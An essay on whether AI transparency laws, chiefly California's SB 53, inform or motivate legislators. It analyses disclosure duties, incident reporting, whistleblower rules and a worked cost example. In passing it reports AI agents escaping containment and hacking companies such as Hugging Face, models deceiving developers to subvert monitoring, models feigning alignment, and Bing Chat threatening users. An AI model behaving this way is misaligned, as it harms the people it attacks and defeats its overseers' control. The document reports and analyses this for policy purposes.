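# Transparency requirements as a first step toward AI regulation: does disclosure by frontier developers inform or motivate legislators?

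## What a transparency law asks of AI developers

A transparency requirement, or disclosure requirement, is a legal duty to reveal information to the public or to a government agency. The company may continue any practice it discloses. Calorie counts on menus work this way. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. California acted first, in September 2025, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called by its bill number, SB 53. Its duties took effect on January 1, 2026. The Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO), which advises California's Legislature, describes them as largely public reporting.

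Many people who want AI governed, and some who doubt that it needs much governing, consider a transparency law a good first step. They argue that legislators cannot tell which rules AI needs because a few companies hold the relevant facts, so the state should require disclosure first and decide on stronger rules afterwards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, calls the underlying difficulty an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy.

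Disclosure could inform legislators by changing what they believe about AI development, in whichever direction. It could also motivate them by making them more willing to devote time and political capital to AI, even if they learn nothing they had not already suspected.

### What outsiders can see

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have built these models "largely behind closed doors", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

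Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The developer controls the machines that store these weights, so before release only its employees and the evaluators and partners it invites can use the model. Employees can use it for their own programming and research during this time. After release, anyone with access can test how the model behaves, but the training data, the results of the company's own tests and the workings of its safeguards stay private unless the company chooses to describe them or the law requires it to.

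Even the developer may learn of problems late. Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cited AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that had worked to hack other companies, sometimes undetected for months.

### Four ways for information to get out

Information about a model can leave a company through publication, a confidential filing with an agency, an incident report or a whistleblower, and each of these channels has different readers.

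Journalists, academics and legislators' aides can read any document a developer publishes on its website. Competitors and criminals can too, which gives the developer a reason, sometimes a good one, to leave information out.

A confidential filing goes only to officials. The developer can be franker because rivals and reporters will not see the document. However, outside experts cannot check the officials' assessment of it, and legislators do not see it unless somebody has the power to pass it on.

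Companies must file an incident report by a deadline after an event, whereas their other documents follow the calendar or the release schedule. An agency normally reads the report first and can warn others. How much companies report this way depends almost entirely on how the legislature defines an incident.

Whistleblowing is the only disclosure channel in which the company does not control the wording. The law forbids the company from silencing or punishing an employee who speaks to certain people, who may be prosecutors, regulators or the employee's own managers.

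### Disclosure, standards, licences and the awkward case of audits

Suppose a developer finishes a model in spring and wants to sell access to it in June. The developer's own tests show that the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them.

Under a disclosure requirement, a developer must publish a summary of the tests run on its model and a description of its safeguards. It may then release the model even if the results are alarming.

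A security standard would require a developer to take particular measures. It might have to keep the weights on machines that only a few vetted employees can reach, or show that its filters stop a given share of requests for attack code. The developer would not need permission to go ahead, but it would break the law if it did so without meeting the standard.

Under a licensing system, a government agency, rather than the developer, decides whether a release can go ahead. The developer applies in spring and submits its evidence. In June the agency may approve the release, attach conditions or refuse.

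An audit, in which a qualified outside body checks a developer's claims or conduct, can support disclosure or restrict what the developer may do, depending on what happens if the developer fails. If the auditor only checks whether the developer ran the tests it described and reported the results fairly, the audit gives readers better information, but the developer can still release the model on schedule after a damning report. If the developer may release the model only after passing, the audit is itself a strict rule. An audit can also help enforce other rules by checking the developer's conduct against its legal duties.

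SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers hire a third-party auditor every year to check their compliance with the bill's safety duties, according to a summary on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation. The Attorney General could have asked for the unredacted audit report. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) from the same week.

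The idea returned in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system for certifying independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. In his executive order, he then asked officials to study two further steps. The first, which stays close to disclosure, was to have outsiders verify the safety documents that developers must already give the state and the public. The second was to station verifiers inside the laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations.

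*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the November recommendations, which go well beyond disclosure. The state would take over setting baseline standards from the companies, developers would have to undergo independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and the state could order a model shut down in an emergency. The proposals also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These rules would be stronger than disclosure requirements because each would constrain what a developer does as well as what it reveals. They were still recommendations in November 2026.

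### SB 53, duty by duty

SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. The Assembly committee called it "very light-touch". The enacted text, available in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), creates the following flows of information.

| Item | Who owes it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | The public |
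| Transparency report: basic facts | All frontier developers | By the time of release | The public |
| Transparency report: risk summaries | Large frontier developers | By the time of release | The public |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services, which may forward it to the Legislature |
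| Warning of imminent danger to life | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| Summary of incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly, beginning January 1, 2027 | The Legislature and the Governor |
| Summary of whistleblower reports | Attorney General | Yearly, beginning January 1, 2027 | The Legislature and the Governor |
| Advice on updating the definitions | Department of Technology | Yearly, the first by January 1, 2027 | The Legislature |

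Coverage depends on training compute and revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to perform that many. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year; an earlier draft set the threshold at $100 million. That draft also let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covers. Under the final text, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and legislators have to enact them.

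The law is also narrow in subject, since nearly everything in it concerns "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes discrimination, privacy and job losses, so legislators will not get facts about those from SB 53.

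#### The framework

Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, when it brings in outside assessors, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. California doesn't prescribe what the approach must be, so a developer could set its danger thresholds very high and still meet the requirement to describe its approach.

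The one duty beyond disclosure is that a developer must comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General can sue if it does not. Because the state enforces rules that the company wrote for itself, a cautious company lawyer has an obvious reason to word them loosely. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter federal law, also observed in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement would have to start from press reports, whistleblowers' tips or the Attorney General's own suspicions. The group was arguing for a position, but its reading fits the text, which provides for no routine inspections of developers.

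#### The transparency report

Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and each substantially modified one. A developer below the revenue threshold has to give only its website and a means of contact, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all this in its system card, the document developers were already publishing with new models.

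A developer must produce a transparency report when it deploys a model, which the Legislature defined as making the model available to a third party. Sharing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A model that a company uses only internally therefore needs no report, however capable it is.

#### Risk from internal use

Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. The enacted version keeps them confidential, exempts them from California's public records law, and requires the office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

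The internal-use summaries may never reach a legislator. The law allows the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services to forward incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, but that clause does not mention the summaries, and neither does the clause on the yearly incident report. This omission is awkward for the argument that transparency is a first step toward regulation, because unreleased models are the part of AI development that outsiders know least about.

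#### Critical safety incidents

Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

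Only the last of these can occur before anyone has been harmed. Under this wording, the theft of a frontier model's weights is not reportable in itself. Earlier drafts were broader. Later ones limited some categories to events that result in harm, a change the Assembly committee listed among the concessions to the bill's opponents.

The restriction mattered in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State officials said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. This may be because a break-in that injures nobody and falls short of a catastrophe can qualify only under the law's deception clause, which has its own conditions. In his September order, Newsom asked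 for options to widen the definition to cover a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the recent ones.

An incident report can be brief. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. Developers file it through a confidential online portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting scheme in place of its own, even one that sends nothing to California. If it did, the state could be unaware of incidents although every developer had complied with the law.

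#### What reaches the Legislature, and when

The law's formal way of informing lawmakers is a yearly incident summary, required beginning January 1, 2027. The Legislature passed SB 813 and AB 1405 in 2026, the law's first year, before any summary was due, so the summaries did not motivate legislators that year.

The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may forward individual incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature at any time, but they are not required to. Before forwarding a report, they must give strong consideration to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

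The summary will also contain little detail, because the office must anonymize and aggregate the incidents and leave out anything that would compromise the same four interests. Aggregation suits thousands of similar events, such as road accidents. But there are only a handful of developers, and few events meet the definition of an incident, so a legislator may receive a small number and little idea of what happened.

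#### Redactions and penalties

Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see an unredacted audit report on request, but SB 53 has no similar clause. An official who doubted a redaction would presumably have to open an investigation.

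The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This gives the published documents legal weight that voluntary ones lacked. Smaller frontier developers must also publish and report, but only large developers face civil penalties for failing to comply. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft, and only the Attorney General can bring the case. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

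#### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The second protection is more valuable because a company can create such a danger without breaking any rule. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

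The law's whistleblower protections cover a small group of employees. Legislators removed contractors late in the process, and an engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work is not covered. Winshell (2025) reported in the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees, but only when they report legal violations, so it does not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

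The protected recipients are the Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to act, but not state legislators. An employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law can testify before a legislative inquiry under the general statute, but one who thinks that a lawful project is dangerous has to tell the Attorney General and rely on that office to inform legislators.

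### The European arrangement

In the European Union, much more of the information goes to a regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, keep technical documentation and give that documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test and secure it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, so the Act combines disclosure with rules of conduct. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also send the office their safety framework and a report on each model, but they need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce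 the risk. European officials can therefore demand details that Californian officials have no routine way to see, though the public may be able to read less than in California. The Commission also proposes new EU legislation, so it would both receive the filings and draft any stronger law, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services has no such legislative role.

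## The argument that disclosure should come first

The case for starting with disclosure grew out of a failed attempt to impose stronger rules first. On September 29, 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power and ignored how people used them. He warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He wanted a solution "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

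Wiener answered in a California State Senate press release that the companies themselves acknowledged real and rapidly increasing risks, and he rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. Both men said the evidence supported them, and outsiders had little way to judge who was right.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had criticized SB 1047, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had supported it, jointly published the proposal *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024) on October 16. They argued that the most advanced research now happens inside a few companies that rarely publish it. They wrote that democratic deliberation is "simply impossible" if the public has no idea what the companies are building. They worried that a misinformed public could pass harmful "clueless laws" or fail to act when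 action was needed.

They proposed four measures. A developer would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, without revealing how it achieved it. It would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow. It would also publish a safety case explaining why it believes its models will not cause a catastrophe, but no regulator would have to approve the safety case. The law would also protect whistleblowers. The first measure goes further than SB 53 later did, because it would apply before release.

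Newsom, meanwhile, had asked three academic leaders to advise the state. Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill, but they wrote that transparency about safety practices "helps clarify if further policy interventions are required". The group had itself learned from company disclosures. It added to its March draft that evidence had grown that models might help novices make weapons of mass destruction and that developers might lose control of their models. Much of this evidence came from system cards. Anthropic, for example, had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Those disclosures were voluntary and their readers were specialists, so the episode shows that experts can use such documents, but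 not whether legislators would.

Three weeks later, Anthropic published its own framework, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which called disclosure a "practical first step" that could "give policymakers the evidence they need to determine if further regulation is warranted". The company argued against rigid government standards because methods for evaluating models go out of date within months. It proposed to cover only the largest developers, with thresholds of perhaps $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. Anthropic had an interest in such a law because it already published a safety framework and system cards, so the law would add little to its own work while requiring less open competitors to publish similar documents.

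By the time SB 53 passed, people who disagreed about most AI policy were describing it in similar words. The libertarian Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, called it a better first step than SB 1047. ARI, which wants much stricter rules, also called it a good first step for transparency. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, presented it as a blueprint for measures that generate evidence, though Singer had been a lead writer of the California Report and so was not neutral.

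### Four premises

The first-step argument depends on four premises:

1. Legislators lack information about AI development that developers have.
2. A law can extract that information at an acceptable cost.
3. Legislators respond to the information.
4. A disclosure law does not make a stronger law less likely.

There is good evidence that developers withhold a lot of information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard that the California working group drew on, rated 14 major developers on openness in 2024. On average, they earned 34 percent of the available marks for disclosing information about training data, 31 percent for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15 percent for disclosing their models' effects after release. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, published in the newsletter Transformer, pointed out that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before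 it published safety test results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Given these practices, a company could sell a model that could help make biological weapons before any politician knew.

But the first premise also requires that the hidden facts bear on what legislators have to decide, and sometimes the developer doesn't know the relevant facts either. In *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kokotajlo described cafeteria conversations at OpenAI about whether the usual training methods might produce a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Some colleagues took the concern seriously and put off dealing with it, some expected planned work to solve it, and others thought it silly. A law could usefully bring that disagreement into the open, but legislators would then have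 to act on a dispute among experts.

The second premise concerns what a company can be made to write down and how burdensome that is. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns businesses about documents in which, say, an engineer notes a possible design flaw, because an opposing lawyer could later use them in court. A law that only asks for existing documents may therefore give companies a reason to produce fewer of them. To get the information, the law has to make developers assess the risk and report the result. Commenting on the working group's draft in March 2025, Anthropic said that transparency could be a "low-cost, high-impact" way to build up evidence if governments did it thoughtfully.

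History supports the first two premises better than the third. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues pointed to the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's researchers modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. Earlier disclosure might have helped legislators in that case. Tobacco companies also hid their own research, but legislators had strong evidence from independent studies in the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer, and the first federal regulation, in 1966, still required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs. The working group similarly concluded that companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available, and that transparency needs to be accompanied by independent verification.

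Few legislators will read a system card that runs to hundreds of pages, so the third premise also depends on intermediaries. The working group favoured public disclosure over filings that only officials see, partly because journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify harms from a technology. These intermediaries can bring alarming findings to legislators in a usable form, but they can also exaggerate or miss what matters.

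The fourth premise is about politics after the law has passed. Legislators who have just regulated AI may feel they have dealt with the subject, and companies can point to the existing law when someone proposes another. Congress could also adopt a disclosure law nationally and forbid states to go further. ARI praised SB 53 but warned that it would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework, because a company that identified a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale would have no duty under the law to reduce it.

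The consequences depend on which premise fails. If companies have nothing useful to reveal, or reveal it badly, a disclosure law produces useless paperwork. If they reveal it and legislators ignore it, other readers may still benefit, including researchers, customers and rival developers. For people who want strong rules, the failure of the fourth premise would be worse, because the disclosure law would have prevented those rules. Opponents of strong rules could see the same failure as a reason to support disclosure.

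The usual reason for requiring disclosure before stronger rules, rather than alongside them, is that rules written early are likely to regulate the wrong things. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, gave an example from SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that works through a problem before answering, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below that threshold. A strict rule built on the threshold would have restrained the wrong models. SB 53 uses the same threshold, so a disclosure requirement can also cover the wrong models, but the mistake does less harm when developers only have to publish a report.

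### Informing lawmakers and motivating them

Ball and Kokotajlo agreed on a law and both relied on disclosure to inform people, but they disagreed about what informed people would decide. In the podcast interview, Ball hoped for a better-informed public debate and thought that AI companies should largely govern themselves over the next couple of years. Kokotajlo wanted government to take more decisions away from the companies, and he thought transparency "sets the stage for more competent weighty regulations".

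In the informing version of the argument, disclosure need not lead to any further rule. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called transparency legislation the right place to start and expected later laws to be narrow and precise as evidence of risks emerged "(if it does)". If five years of reports showed safeguards holding, tests finding little and incidents staying rare, legislators who had leaned toward a licensing system could reasonably drop the idea, and the disclosure law would have served its purpose.

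On the view that disclosure motivates legislators, they may already suspect that AI is dangerous but have other priorities or fear a fight with a rich industry. Disclosure gives them an occasion to act, such as a headline, a hearing or a company's own admission that they can quote. This view fits the political difficulty that Amodei recalled in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, after he had come to favour binding rules. He wrote that it had been hard to convince most policymakers and companies that anything except a hands-off approach made sense, so safety advocates backed transparency laws and similar measures, which "felt like all that was possible".

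Legislators' behaviour could show whether disclosure informs them or mainly motivates them. If it informs them, reassuring reports should weaken support for new rules about as reliably as alarming reports strengthen it. If it mainly motivates them, their response should depend on publicity. They would then introduce more bills after a vivid incident than after a dull but more informative appendix, and reassuring reports would have almost no effect.

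Casper and colleagues relied on the version of the argument in which disclosure informs legislators when they answered the worry that reporting duties are a slippery slope to heavier regulation. They argued that if stronger rules followed, it would be because the new information had persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should hardly be protected from its own access to information. This reply is fair if policymakers are persuaded by the information, though it works less well against an opponent who expects an ambiguous but frightening report to lead to a bad law.

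### What a report could be worth

An example with invented numbers shows when disclosure is worthwhile. Suppose a strong rule would cost society 10 units and prevent all the harm from a certain kind of AI system. Without the rule, the harm will be 40 units if the danger is real and zero if it is not. Legislators estimate a 0.2 probability that the danger is real. The expected harm is then 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than the rule's cost of 10, so they adopt no rule. The rule would be worth adopting only if the probability rose above 10/40, or 0.25.

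Now add a disclosure law. It produces a report that signals danger 70 percent of the time when the danger is real and 10 percent of the time when it is not. The probability of a signal is

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22.

Of that 0.22, real danger accounts for 0.14, so a signal raises the probability of danger to 0.14/0.22, or about 0.64. That is well above 0.25, and legislators adopt the rule. If the report contains no signal, the probability falls to 0.06/0.78, or about 0.08, and they leave the industry alone. Society pays for the rule 22 percent of the time and suffers an undetected danger 6 percent of the time, so the expected cost is

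0.22 × 10 + 0.06 × 40 = 4.6.

Disclosure has saved 3.4 units. It is worth having if writing, checking and reading the reports costs less than that.

The saving shrinks quickly when something goes wrong:

| Situation | Expected cost | Saving from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, no rule | 8 | n/a |
| A perfect report | 2 | 6 |
| Signals 70% of real dangers, 10% false alarms | 4.6 | 3.4 |
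| Same report, but legislators act on only half the signals | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Companies write vaguely: signals 30% of real dangers, 10% false alarms | 7 | 1 |
| Original report, but half the harm occurs before the rule takes effect | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| Signals equally often whether or not the danger is real | 8 | 0 |
| Legislators ignore the report | 8 | 0 |

A report that signals equally often in both cases, however long and detailed, is worth nothing because it leaves the probability at 0.2. Legislators might act on only half the signals because they are busy, or because they think the disclosure law has already dealt with the problem, in which case the fourth premise has partly failed.

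In this example, delaying a rule until half the harm has happened eliminates more than four-fifths of the saving, and AI can change a great deal in the years that a legislature may need to pass a law. An argument for disclosure first therefore also supports reading the reports early and legislating quickly if the findings are bad.

With a different starting belief, the benefit comes entirely from reassuring reports, which let legislators avoid regulating. If they initially give the danger a probability of 0.3, the expected harm is 12, so without a report they will adopt the rule at a cost of 10. With the original report, they can skip the rule whenever there is no signal, which lowers the expected cost to 6.4.

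A report that contains no information can still change the result by motivating legislators. At a starting probability of 0.3, if caution or inertia kept legislators from acting, society would face an expected cost of 12, and publicity that got them to pass the rule would save 2. At 0.2, the same publicity would lead them to pass a rule that costs 2 more than it is worth. The value of motivating legislators therefore depends on whether their existing beliefs already justify the rule.

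### Does asking for evidence favour delay?

Some people who want AI regulated distrust all appeals to evidence, because an industry can always ask for more of it. Casper and colleagues make this argument in detail, mainly against Newsom's veto and a statement that 17 researchers published five days before it. That statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), argued that "highly committal policy" should rest on evidence of risk that meets "a high evidentiary standard".

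According to Casper and colleagues, a high bar for evidence favors inaction because the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to reveal. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users in 2023. Researchers study easily measured harms more than others. And a system can look safe until its first disaster, as the space shuttle Challenger did through nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. The paper also presents a 2024 letter against SB 1047 by members of Congress, testimony on tobacco from 1965 and an article on climate from 1990 for readers to tell apart. The passages are uncomfortably similar, but that doesn't settle whether the writers of the 2024 letter were wrong, because people also ask for more evidence when they need it.

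This criticism applies more to a policy of waiting than to a disclosure law, and Casper and colleagues recommend disclosure themselves. They distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from "process" regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient would be substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts would be process. They argue that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules at once. Their 15 proposals include registering frontier models, reporting incidents, documenting security and having outsiders assess risks. Requiring outside risk assessments would go further than SB 53 does.

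The 17 researchers had also called for more transparency and thought that requirements for advanced models would help with risk analysis. So the two groups disagree less about the first step than their argument suggests. They differ on how much proof a legislature should want before taking the second step.

That difference could still undo the first-step argument. In the example, a signal raises the probability of danger to 0.64, and the costs justify a rule at any probability above 0.25. A legislature that required a probability of 0.9 would never act on such a report, so disclosure would save nothing. Even if the companies complied fully and their reports were accurate, opponents could still say after each one that the science was unsettled.

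One remedy is to agree in advance on what evidence would justify action. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues proposed a blueprint that would match particular capabilities or demonstrated harms to candidate policies, so that people who disagree about which of these will appear could still agree on how to respond if they do. Casper and colleagues found the proposed milestones "unworkably vague", with some reason, since it is hard to tell when they would be complete. The idea is still useful. A legislature might resolve, for instance, to hold hearings on mandatory security standards once two developers report that their models can give novices real help with a biological weapon. SB 53 contains no such trigger, and although a later legislature could ignore one, it would have to explain why.

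It also helps to accept more kinds of evidence, because a standard that counts only deaths and damage can't be met until people have already been harmed. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues included simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries, and observed that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm.

### Does disclosure presume the danger?

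Other critics think that even a reporting duty goes too far because it assumes the danger is real. A California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 summarized their view that the evidence is too limited to justify regulation and that early safeguards could stifle innovation. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, quoted a statement against SB 1047 that attacked the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment". Chamber of Progress' *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) complained that the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction". Both complaints concerned a bill with far heavier duties, but Chamber of Progress raised a related one against SB 53. According to Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, a policy analyst for the group wrote that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork,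 not tangible harm".

The simplest reply is that uncertainty makes information more valuable. A company can report that it looked for a danger and found none, and a legislator who expects that result should want it on record. Ball and Ramakrishnan went further and suggested that the chief task of frontier AI regulation for now is to reduce uncertainty and disagreement. Casper and colleagues added that many process rules have a small downside, since a badly drawn threshold means that some companies do more paperwork than intended.

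This reply works less well for confirmed sceptics than for people who are unsure. If a legislator initially puts the probability of danger at 1 percent, an alarm from the same report, with its 70 percent detection rate and 10 percent false alarm rate, raises that to about 7 percent. This is still far below the 25 percent at which the rule becomes worthwhile. Most of the alarms this legislator sees will be false, so ignoring them is sensible and the report has no value. For any starting probability below about 4.5 percent, a reporting duty of this quality adds costs without any benefit.

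If better reports cut false alarms to 1 percent, the same signal would raise the sceptic's belief from 1 percent to about 41 percent, and even this legislator should vote for the rule. Part of the dispute over whether disclosure presumes too much is therefore about how good the tests are. The critics have reason to doubt them, since Bommasani, Singer and colleagues themselves described evaluation methods in 2025 as "nascent and ad hoc". Publishing the methods along with the results lets outside scientists look for faults, but until they find them, legislators may mistake weak tests for strong ones.

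The claim that the dangers are hypothetical has also become harder to defend since 2024. The hacks by AI agents in 2026 don't show that a catastrophe is likely, but a legislator who has read about them has less reason to start by putting the chance of one at 1 percent.

The critics' argument about selection is stronger. A disclosure law has to say what companies must report, and that choice reflects a view about which dangers matter. A legislator who relied on SB 53's reports, which focus narrowly on catastrophic risk, could come to think of AI policy mainly as preventing disasters.

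## What the disclosures contain, and whether they are merely symbolic

A law is symbolic if it satisfies the demand for action while revealing nothing that could change a decision. Anyone who calls SB 53 symbolic has to show that it does both. If the law revealed nothing but legislators kept pressing for action, it would be useless, but it would not have taken the place of other measures. It would be partly effective if it gave useful facts to someone with power, even if legislators then stopped pressing for more.

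To be more than symbolic, a disclosure only has to reveal something that could change a decision. Even a long document doesn't do that if careful and reckless developers would write the same words.

The companies' attitudes to the law are poor evidence of whether the disclosures are merely symbolic, and the documents themselves are a better guide. About a month after SB 53 took effect, Senator Wiener said that it was too soon to judge the law but that opposition showed it was "actually doing something", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. But companies may object to paperwork as readily as to exposure. OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025, then argued in August 2026 that the law should go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that a tougher law might also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

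### What companies disclosed before the law

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), published weeks before SB 53's duties began, provides the best baseline. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company states how much computing power it used in training and whether it names the outsiders who tested a model before release. Seven companies reported on their own practices, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six, including Anthropic.

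Developers averaged about 41 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI's score fell 14 points in a year, Google's 6 and Anthropic's 5. Meta's fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI, Stanford's AI research institute.

These falls overstate how much companies stopped disclosing. The project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the team added new indicators and made several others stricter. A company could therefore lose points without withholding anything it had previously published. Four of the 13 companies were also new to the index, and two of those shared the lowest score. Some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its training compute, energy use and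 carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

The average also covers too much to be very useful to a legislator. It includes water use and data workers' pay, which someone drafting a security standard doesn't need. The findings on testing are more relevant. Companies tended to publish results from many tests, but they rarely described their methods well enough for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model that has already seen the answers can score well without having the skill, and a legislator can't tell from the score whether this happened. Companies publish even fewer results on fairness or privacy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models rarely report scores on benchmarks for responsible AI.

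### Promises with room to move

Legislators also need to know what companies will do if they find a danger in testing. Companies should explain this in their safety frameworks, but outsiders have mostly found vague promises there.

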